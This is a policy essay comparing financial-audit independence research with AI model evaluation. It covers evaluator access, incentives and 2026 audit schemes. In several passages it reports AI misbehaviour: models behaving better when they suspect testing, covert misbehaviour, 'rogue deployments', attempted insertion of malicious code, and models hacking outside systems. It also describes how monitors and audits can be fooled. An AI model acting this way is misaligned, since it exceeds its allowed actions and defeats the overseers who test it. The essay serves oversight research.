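An accounting firm with a new client has to learn how the business makes money and where its records are weak. Over the years, the firm's auditors may also grow friendly with the managers, or reluctant to question figures they approved before. Researchers have tried to find out whether knowing the client improves audits more than this friendliness and reluctance weaken them.

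*Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the largest American accounting firms, matched by industry and size. Accounts were of lower quality when the auditor had worked for the company for two or three years than when it had done so for four to eight, and they were no worse after nine years or more than after four to eight. This suggests that knowledge of the client matters, but companies with messy accounts may also change auditors more often.

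Mandatory rotation is a better test, because the company doesn't choose when to switch. Italy has required listed companies to change auditors periodically since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, while charging about 16% less. Yet the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. The extra work apparently didn't make up for what the new auditors didn't yet know about the company.

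Other studies support changing the partner who signs a company's audit. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, found that in Australia, partners who had served a financially distressed client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might fail. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied China, where the partner must step aside after five years but the firm can stay. In the outgoing partner's last year and the successor's first, auditors more often required companies to correct their accounts before publishing them. A partner who expects a colleague to soon inspect the files has a reason to be careful, and the firm keeps its knowledge of the client.

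General expertise can lead an auditor to report more problems, while familiarity with one client can lead the auditor to report fewer. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, and also when they had visited the same factory before. The factories may have improved between visits, which would explain part of the second result. If familiarity explains the rest, a factory is best audited by an experienced auditor who has not visited it before.

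### What AI evaluators can see

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes a similar case for outside evaluators of AI. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but argues that detecting *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes different skills from building models. An outside team, it says, can learn those skills by working with several developers. Apollo would gain work if companies agreed, but its argument is more credible because it admits what developers know better.

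Outside experts can use those skills only if they have enough time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually use existing tools to check for obvious problems, but they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Brundage and colleagues found that access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. However, longer access can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that evaluators test a version nobody will use.

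Evaluators also need to see inside the model. With *black-box* access, they can send prompts and read replies, sometimes including the model's reasoning. With *white-box* access, they can also inspect and alter its internal activity. White-box access matters because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages where it speculated that it was being tested. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An outsider who could not edit the reasoning would have seen only the lower figure.

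Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough either. Anthropic found that in 0.8% of cases Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but in 6.5% its internal activity showed signs of this awareness that it did not write down. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators.

Evaluators' access to models currently varies even within a single evaluation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. It could read the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so the same experts could miss something in GPT-5 that they would have caught in the Anthropic models.

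A developer can also withhold a model altogether. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting the UK institute test it first, although similar US organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute has public funding and a large technical staff, but it can't learn much about a model it can't use.

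Even full access to the finished model may come too late. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It proposed embedding evaluators in the company for long periods. They would learn more, but an evaluator who works beside the same staff for years could become as reluctant to criticise them as a long-serving audit partner can be to criticise a client.

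### What evaluators may publish

The terms of access can give an evaluator a new stake. OpenAI says it never ties outside evaluators' pay to their results. But its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. An evaluator that wants to keep working with unreleased models still has a reason to avoid a dispute over wording.

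METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, with the full reasoning, and to much private information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact their private information, or leave the project silently before approving the use of that information.

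METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, though any careful author might have done the same. METR learned much more than most outsiders do, but it became somewhat less free to criticise.

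### What outsiders found

Outsiders have still found errors that developers missed. While reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR learned through private correspondence that the company had counted the missing survey answer as negative.

METR also brought relevant expertise. It had run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, and the results made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately, so it gave the survey less weight. But Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator of automation in other dangerous fields, and METR said it lacked the expertise in areas such as cybersecurity to investigate that assumption deeply.

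Private information could make METR more or less favourable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR softened one objection after learning more about a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had done a basic human check of those. Details of how training had changed since Opus 4.5 made METR less willing to assume that the two models would behave alike.

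Anthropic also disclosed that flaws in one sabotage test had probably made the model look more capable than it was. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered flaws. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that more remained to be found.

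Neither review overturned Anthropic's main conclusion. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but "not negligible". Anthropic did revise its reports in response to outside criticism. During an earlier review, METR (2025) obtained extra private evidence, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions.

METR's agreement depended partly on evidence from after the release. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. For the review of automated research, Anthropic first shared its private supplement on 6 March, when the model was already public, and METR published its findings on 8 May. A resolver who had to decide before launch would have had neither the record of public use nor those two months, and might have held back a safe model for lack of evidence.

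The UK institute has found problems by testing models directly. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of cybersecurity tests on seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond what the task allowed. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters against misuse, so the 19 actions don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It is unclear whether the developers had already seen such behaviour in their own tests.

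### Testing a rival's model

A competing developer has more relevant expertise than most outsiders. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could complete the tests.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that, of the four OpenAI models Anthropic tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI (2025) replied that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It also valued the tests of behaviour outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing. The exchange therefore widened the range of tests more than it exposed unknown faults.

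OpenAI, in turn, found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of questions in its tests for false statements. They also generally resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, however, they did about as well as o3 once OpenAI had accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. If OpenAI had published the raw scores without checking them, it would have made a competitor's models look less safe than they were.

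A rival has a stake because it may win customers if the other company's model looks dangerous. When two companies test each other's models, each also has a reason to be lenient, since the other could retaliate with a harsh report. Both benefit if the public believes that the industry tests itself responsibly. A rival's praise is more convincing when it goes against the rival's own interests. For example, OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, a result that could help Anthropic win customers.

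But OpenAI had built that test from attacks that worked on its own models. Other models might not share those weaknesses, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. A test that OpenAI's models had been trained to pass would have favoured OpenAI instead. Either bias can arise without anyone intending it. OpenAI also warned that exact comparisons were unfair because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. A rival's engineers know how to test AI models in general, but they don't know a particular model as well as its developers do.

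### Scoring insiders and outsiders

An experiment could show whether independence is worth the loss of inside knowledge. Before a release, the developer's staff and a group of outsiders would study the same file of evidence, while a second group of outsiders would see only public information. Everyone would estimate the chance of specific events, such as someone finding a universal jailbreak within three months. They would seal their forecasts, and scorers who didn't know who had made each one would later score them against what happened.

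Suppose the forecasts cover 50 possible dangers and ten of them appear. The results in the table are invented, and everyone in a group makes the same forecasts. The last column is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the danger appeared, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

| Forecasters | Chance given to the 10 dangers that appeared | Chance given to the 40 that did not | Average squared error |
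|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 20% | 5% | 0.130 |
| Outsiders with the same file | 30% | 15% | 0.116 |
| Outsiders with public information | 30% | 30% | 0.170 |

The staff can tell real dangers from imaginary ones as well as the informed outsiders can, since both groups rate the real ones 15 points higher. But on average the staff expect only 8% of the dangers to appear, when 20% do. That gap could come from their stake. The outsiders with public information don't lean towards safety in this way, but they can't tell the dangers apart and do worst. Given these results, the developer should share its evidence with independent evaluators and let them decide. If the staff had the lowest error instead, Scout's argument would look much stronger.

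The staff would also know things not in the file, and they might be optimistic for reasons unrelated to their stake. Adding university experts or former employees who no longer hold shares could help separate these explanations. A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed because nobody tries to use it, so the developer would need to preserve the model and let testers keep probing it for months after release. Even then, the experiment would provide little evidence about catastrophes, which should be too rare to score.

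Such an experiment could build on an existing survey and an existing assessment. METR suggested letting respondents to Anthropic's staff survey give any percentage in future, which would turn their answers about the next three months into forecasts that can be scored. METR also tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. METR could then ask its own reviewers and each company's staff for sealed forecasts before the two groups exchange views.

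## How current AI audit schemes choose, pay and check auditors

Without waiting for evidence of that kind, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Legislators in Congress and several states have written their own audit schemes, and the European Union already has one. Under nearly all of these schemes, the company chooses its auditor.

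### The White House Accord

The December agreement added dates to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of the six companies signed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

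The last layer could make a difference because, under the Accord, an auditor's warning would also reach board members. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

But the auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A company that designed its controls to catch only minor problems could pass with a dangerous model, as long as the controls caught those problems.

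The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and wants AI companies to police themselves. The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

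The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, so each can write its standards knowing who will apply them, perhaps with the auditor's advice. The auditor's job is also still vague. In the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor is "to monitor model safety", which is broader than checking whether controls work. Which of the two the auditor does will depend on each contract.

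In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with staff who would observe models during training and talk directly to Anthropic employees. *Accenture as an AI referee?* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post based on an Engadget report, welcomes that access but objects that the scope of the work and the reporting procedure were still undefined. Accenture also earns its money by helping businesses adopt new technology, so it may want good relations with Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the evaluation. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

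### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits of the largest American developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate. Auditors would therefore have a broader task than under the Accord, because they could find that a company had followed its own rules but that the rules were too weak.

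Another summary, by PRIA, describes the audits as annual and puts the threshold for the largest developers at $5 billion in revenue. A federal official would license the verifiers under conflict-of-interest rules, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would monitor whether the market had enough verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bad audit result could therefore lead to action, as it sometimes did in Gujarat.

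IAPP's *A view from DC* describes an earlier draft of the bill that called for more frequent audits, twice a year, and shielded verifiers from liability. The shield would have given verifiers less to lose from issuing a false pass.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

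California's SB 813 would have rewarded AI developers for certification rather than requiring it. According to AI Frontiers, developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general would have gained a shield from liability for harm. The bill needed to limit developers' incentive to find a lenient certifier, but the shield would have strengthened it. A certificate would have been valuable in court, and developers would have lost less if it turned out to be wrong. The bill failed in 2026, though similar proposals will probably return.

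Connecticut has gone further than California, though it offers companies less in return for certification. Its governor signed SB 5 on 27 May (National Law Review, *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut*, 2026). One section sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. They will check AI models against defined risks, according to BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it.

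According to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026), the pilot is meant to evaluate whether outside verification works. If enough companies took part, the department could assign verifiers at random to half of them, let the other half choose their own, and compare both groups' verdicts with those of a second team. Usually, though, developers in these schemes select and pay their verifiers.

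The federal FRONTIER Act could disrupt the state schemes. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas including auditing. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it seems to offer companies a benefit without imposing a duty. Illinois's SB 315, which the state's legislature passed in 2026, seems more likely to be overridden because its main feature is a requirement for independent audits.

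### The EU code

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that signs the chapter on safety must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its riskiest models, in addition to testing them itself.

A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting about four weeks, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer judges first whether they apply, and it gains from deciding that they do.

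When an outside test takes place, the developer appoints the evaluator. The developer must give the evaluator enough time, access and information, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission. The evaluator's report goes to the EU's AI Office along with the developer's own.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This comes closer to a second check on an evaluator's work than anything in the American schemes. But the AI Act's fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, fall on the developer, so an evaluator that missed a danger would lose only its reputation.

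### The schemes compared

| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | Bill, not passed | Failed | Signed into law in May | In use, voluntary |
| Who selects the auditor | The company | The developer, among licensed firms | The developer, among accredited bodies | The developer, among up to five approved firms | The developer |
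| Who pays | The company | The developer | The developer | The developer | Not fixed, but the developer must supply resources |
| Who sets the standard | The companies | The developer writes a framework and the verifier judges it | The accredited body | State law and defined risks | The code sets the procedure, the developer its own risk limits |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody outside the company | A federal licensing official | The attorney general, through accreditation | The consumer protection department, through approval | The AI Office, which can run its own tests |
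| Who sees the results | The board committee | Federal overseers | Courts, if the developer relied on them | Courts, if the developer relies on them | The AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases |
| What a false pass costs the auditor | Reputation | Possibly its licence | Possibly its accreditation | Possibly its approval | Reputation |

For the three American schemes with licensed or accredited verifiers, the first two answers describe how developers would typically find and pay them.

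A licensing office can reject a firm that lacks expertise or owns shares in its client, but it can't tell whether a verdict was right without a back-check, in which someone tests the same model again. Gujarat certified its auditors too, but they still filed false readings. None of the five schemes makes an auditor pay for harm it failed to prevent, as compulsory insurance would.

### Advice from the audit industry

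In November two executives of firms that audit technology companies criticised the Accord for lacking rules about auditors. One, Avani Desai, is chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited checks of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

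Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm for a narrow assessment and gets a favourable report. If the firm helped design the controls, it is judging its own work. Customers may also take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the serious risks fell outside the assessment's scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent reviews of assessors' work.

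Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argued for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He presents a credible market as protecting both the public and careful auditors, whom careless ones could otherwise undercut. An auditor who spends three months on a job can't match the price of one who spends three weeks, and a client that only needs a signature has little reason to pay the difference.

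Both firms would gain from such rules. Accreditation brings work to firms that already have it and keeps out cheaper competitors. It could also keep out small research groups that know more about AI but have never gone through accreditation. Desai's article does disclose that Schellman sells the services under discussion.

Readers can accept the main criticism without trusting either firm, because they can check that the Accord calls for an independent auditor but doesn't define "independent". The proposed remedies deserve more caution, because every item on Desai's list is compatible with a developer choosing and paying its auditor, which is how established audit firms already do business. Desai does concede that neither assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and records, nor technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, are qualified by that background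 alone to assess everything. That concession could mean less work for established audit firms.

### Starting before the rules are ready

The best defence of the Accord is its speed. The companies have promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while SB 813 has failed and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Even a poorly designed audit could find a broken alarm this winter. Early audits would also show what the work costs and which kinds of access auditors need. Legislators would have to guess at both if they wrote detailed rules first.

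The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start". Basu contrasts this with the reaction of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the matter as settled.

An earlier promise of this kind shows that the tightening may not happen. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. Some of these called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). More than three years later, the Accord does not specify who would do so either.

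Starting audits quickly can also make later reform harder. Once six audit firms have contracts, they stand to lose them if the government begins assigning auditors by lot. Short contracts would make the change easier, but an auditor on a one-year contract depends on the company to renew it. The companies could avoid both problems with multi-year contracts that end automatically if a common system of assignment begins.

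### Redesigning the Accord

The Gujarat reform combined random assignment, payment from a central fund and back-checks. The Accord has none of these, but it is a reasonable place to test them because it covers only six companies and because it is easier to measure whether an alarm works than whether a model is safe.

Someone first has to decide who is qualified to be an auditor. If the six companies drew up the list of auditors, they could leave out the harshest candidates. The administration could draw it up instead, but it has praised the Accord as proof that the industry can govern itself, so it may not welcome an auditor who finds otherwise. It would be safer to publish the entry requirements and admit every team that meets them.

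Given Desai's point about expertise, each audit team could pair an audit firm with a group of technical evaluators. If four of each qualified, they could form 16 pairs, but at least one technical group would have to audit more than one of the six companies. Conflicts of interest would reduce the choice further. For instance, Accenture could not audit Anthropic, and no group could audit a developer whose safeguards it had helped build. If this left a company with only two eligible groups, the company could stay on good terms with both, and drawing lots would achieve little.

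Each assignment could last three years, to give a new team time to learn how the company works, and the company would not be allowed to end it early. The next team would then be chosen by a new draw that excluded the outgoing team.

**A fee collector.** Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate access would cost $1 million or more. At $1 million each, six audits a year would cost $6 million, and adding a quarter for back-checks would bring the total to $7.5 million, or $1.25 million per company. The companies can easily afford that, since OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September, according to Basu.

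The collector would not need to know anything about AI. A bank could hold the money and release it under fixed rules, as long as the companies paid in advance and could not withhold a fee after a bad report.

Setting the right fee is harder. The researchers in Gujarat knew what a full set of pollution readings cost, but hardly anyone has carried out the kind of audit the Accord describes. With a flat fee, a team that found something strange in its last week would have to investigate at its own expense, which would give it a reason not to look. The fund should therefore keep a reserve for extra work, and someone other than the audited company should decide when to release it.

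An auditor could test a company's monitoring by staging forbidden acts and counting how many the monitoring catches. For example, the auditor might have an AI agent try 100 times to connect to a computer outside its test environment. A second team could repeat the test only if the company preserved the same versions of the model and monitoring software, and the auditor recorded exactly how it staged each attempt.

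If the monitoring truly catches 90% of attempts and two honest teams each stage 100, their results will differ by chance by more than 8 percentage points about one time in 20. An auditor could therefore add 5 points to every result, and any single comparison would probably not expose it. Over 20 such tests, however, the differences between honest teams would usually average less than 2 points, so a steady bias of 5 points in the company's favour would stand out. The back-checkers should publish this average for each auditor.

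Gujarat's back-checkers repeated a random fifth of the readings. That share would be too small if a single result could decide the audit, because the sample would miss a false result four times in five. The second team should repeat every test that the verdict depends on, and a random sample of the others.

The second team should also try some attacks of its own, because if it only copied the first team's methods, it would copy their weaknesses too. If its own attacks get past the monitoring more often than the first team's did, it may just be more skilful, so that result should count against the company's controls but not against the auditor.

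### Where AI is harder than smoke

The second team in an AI audit would need access to an unreleased model, usually on the developer's own computers, where the developer could watch the tests. A separate secure site would prevent that but add to the risk of leaks. This risk is a fair reason for developers to object to back-checks, but also a convenient one if they want to avoid scrutiny.

Models also change quickly. A back-check on a preserved copy would show whether the auditor had reported honestly, but it might be of little use in judging the model customers were using by then.

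Gujarat's audits were mandatory, but participation in the Accord is voluntary, so a company assigned a strict auditor could leave and withdraw its contribution. Leaving would be embarrassing, but perhaps less so than a damning report. Auditors who feared that a company would leave would have a reason to be lenient, even though no company had chosen them. Random assignment therefore needs a law, or at least a contract that commits each company for several years before it knows which auditor it will get.

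The most serious difficulty is that the tests measure the risk only indirectly. A boiler test measures particles in the fumes, which are the pollution that the regulator wants to limit, but a staged break-in only stands in for whatever a future model might do, and it can cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the auditors thought of. Two teams could agree that a monitor catches 90% of staged attempts and both be wrong about how well it would detect a model that was trying to avoid notice.

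Repeating a test can't settle whether 90% is good enough, either, so the fund could not pay auditors for accuracy on such questions. Two panels could judge the same file separately, and their rate of disagreement would show how much a verdict depended on who gave it. But nobody would catch a lenient judgement afterwards, so it matters even more that the company did not choose the people who made it and cannot replace them.
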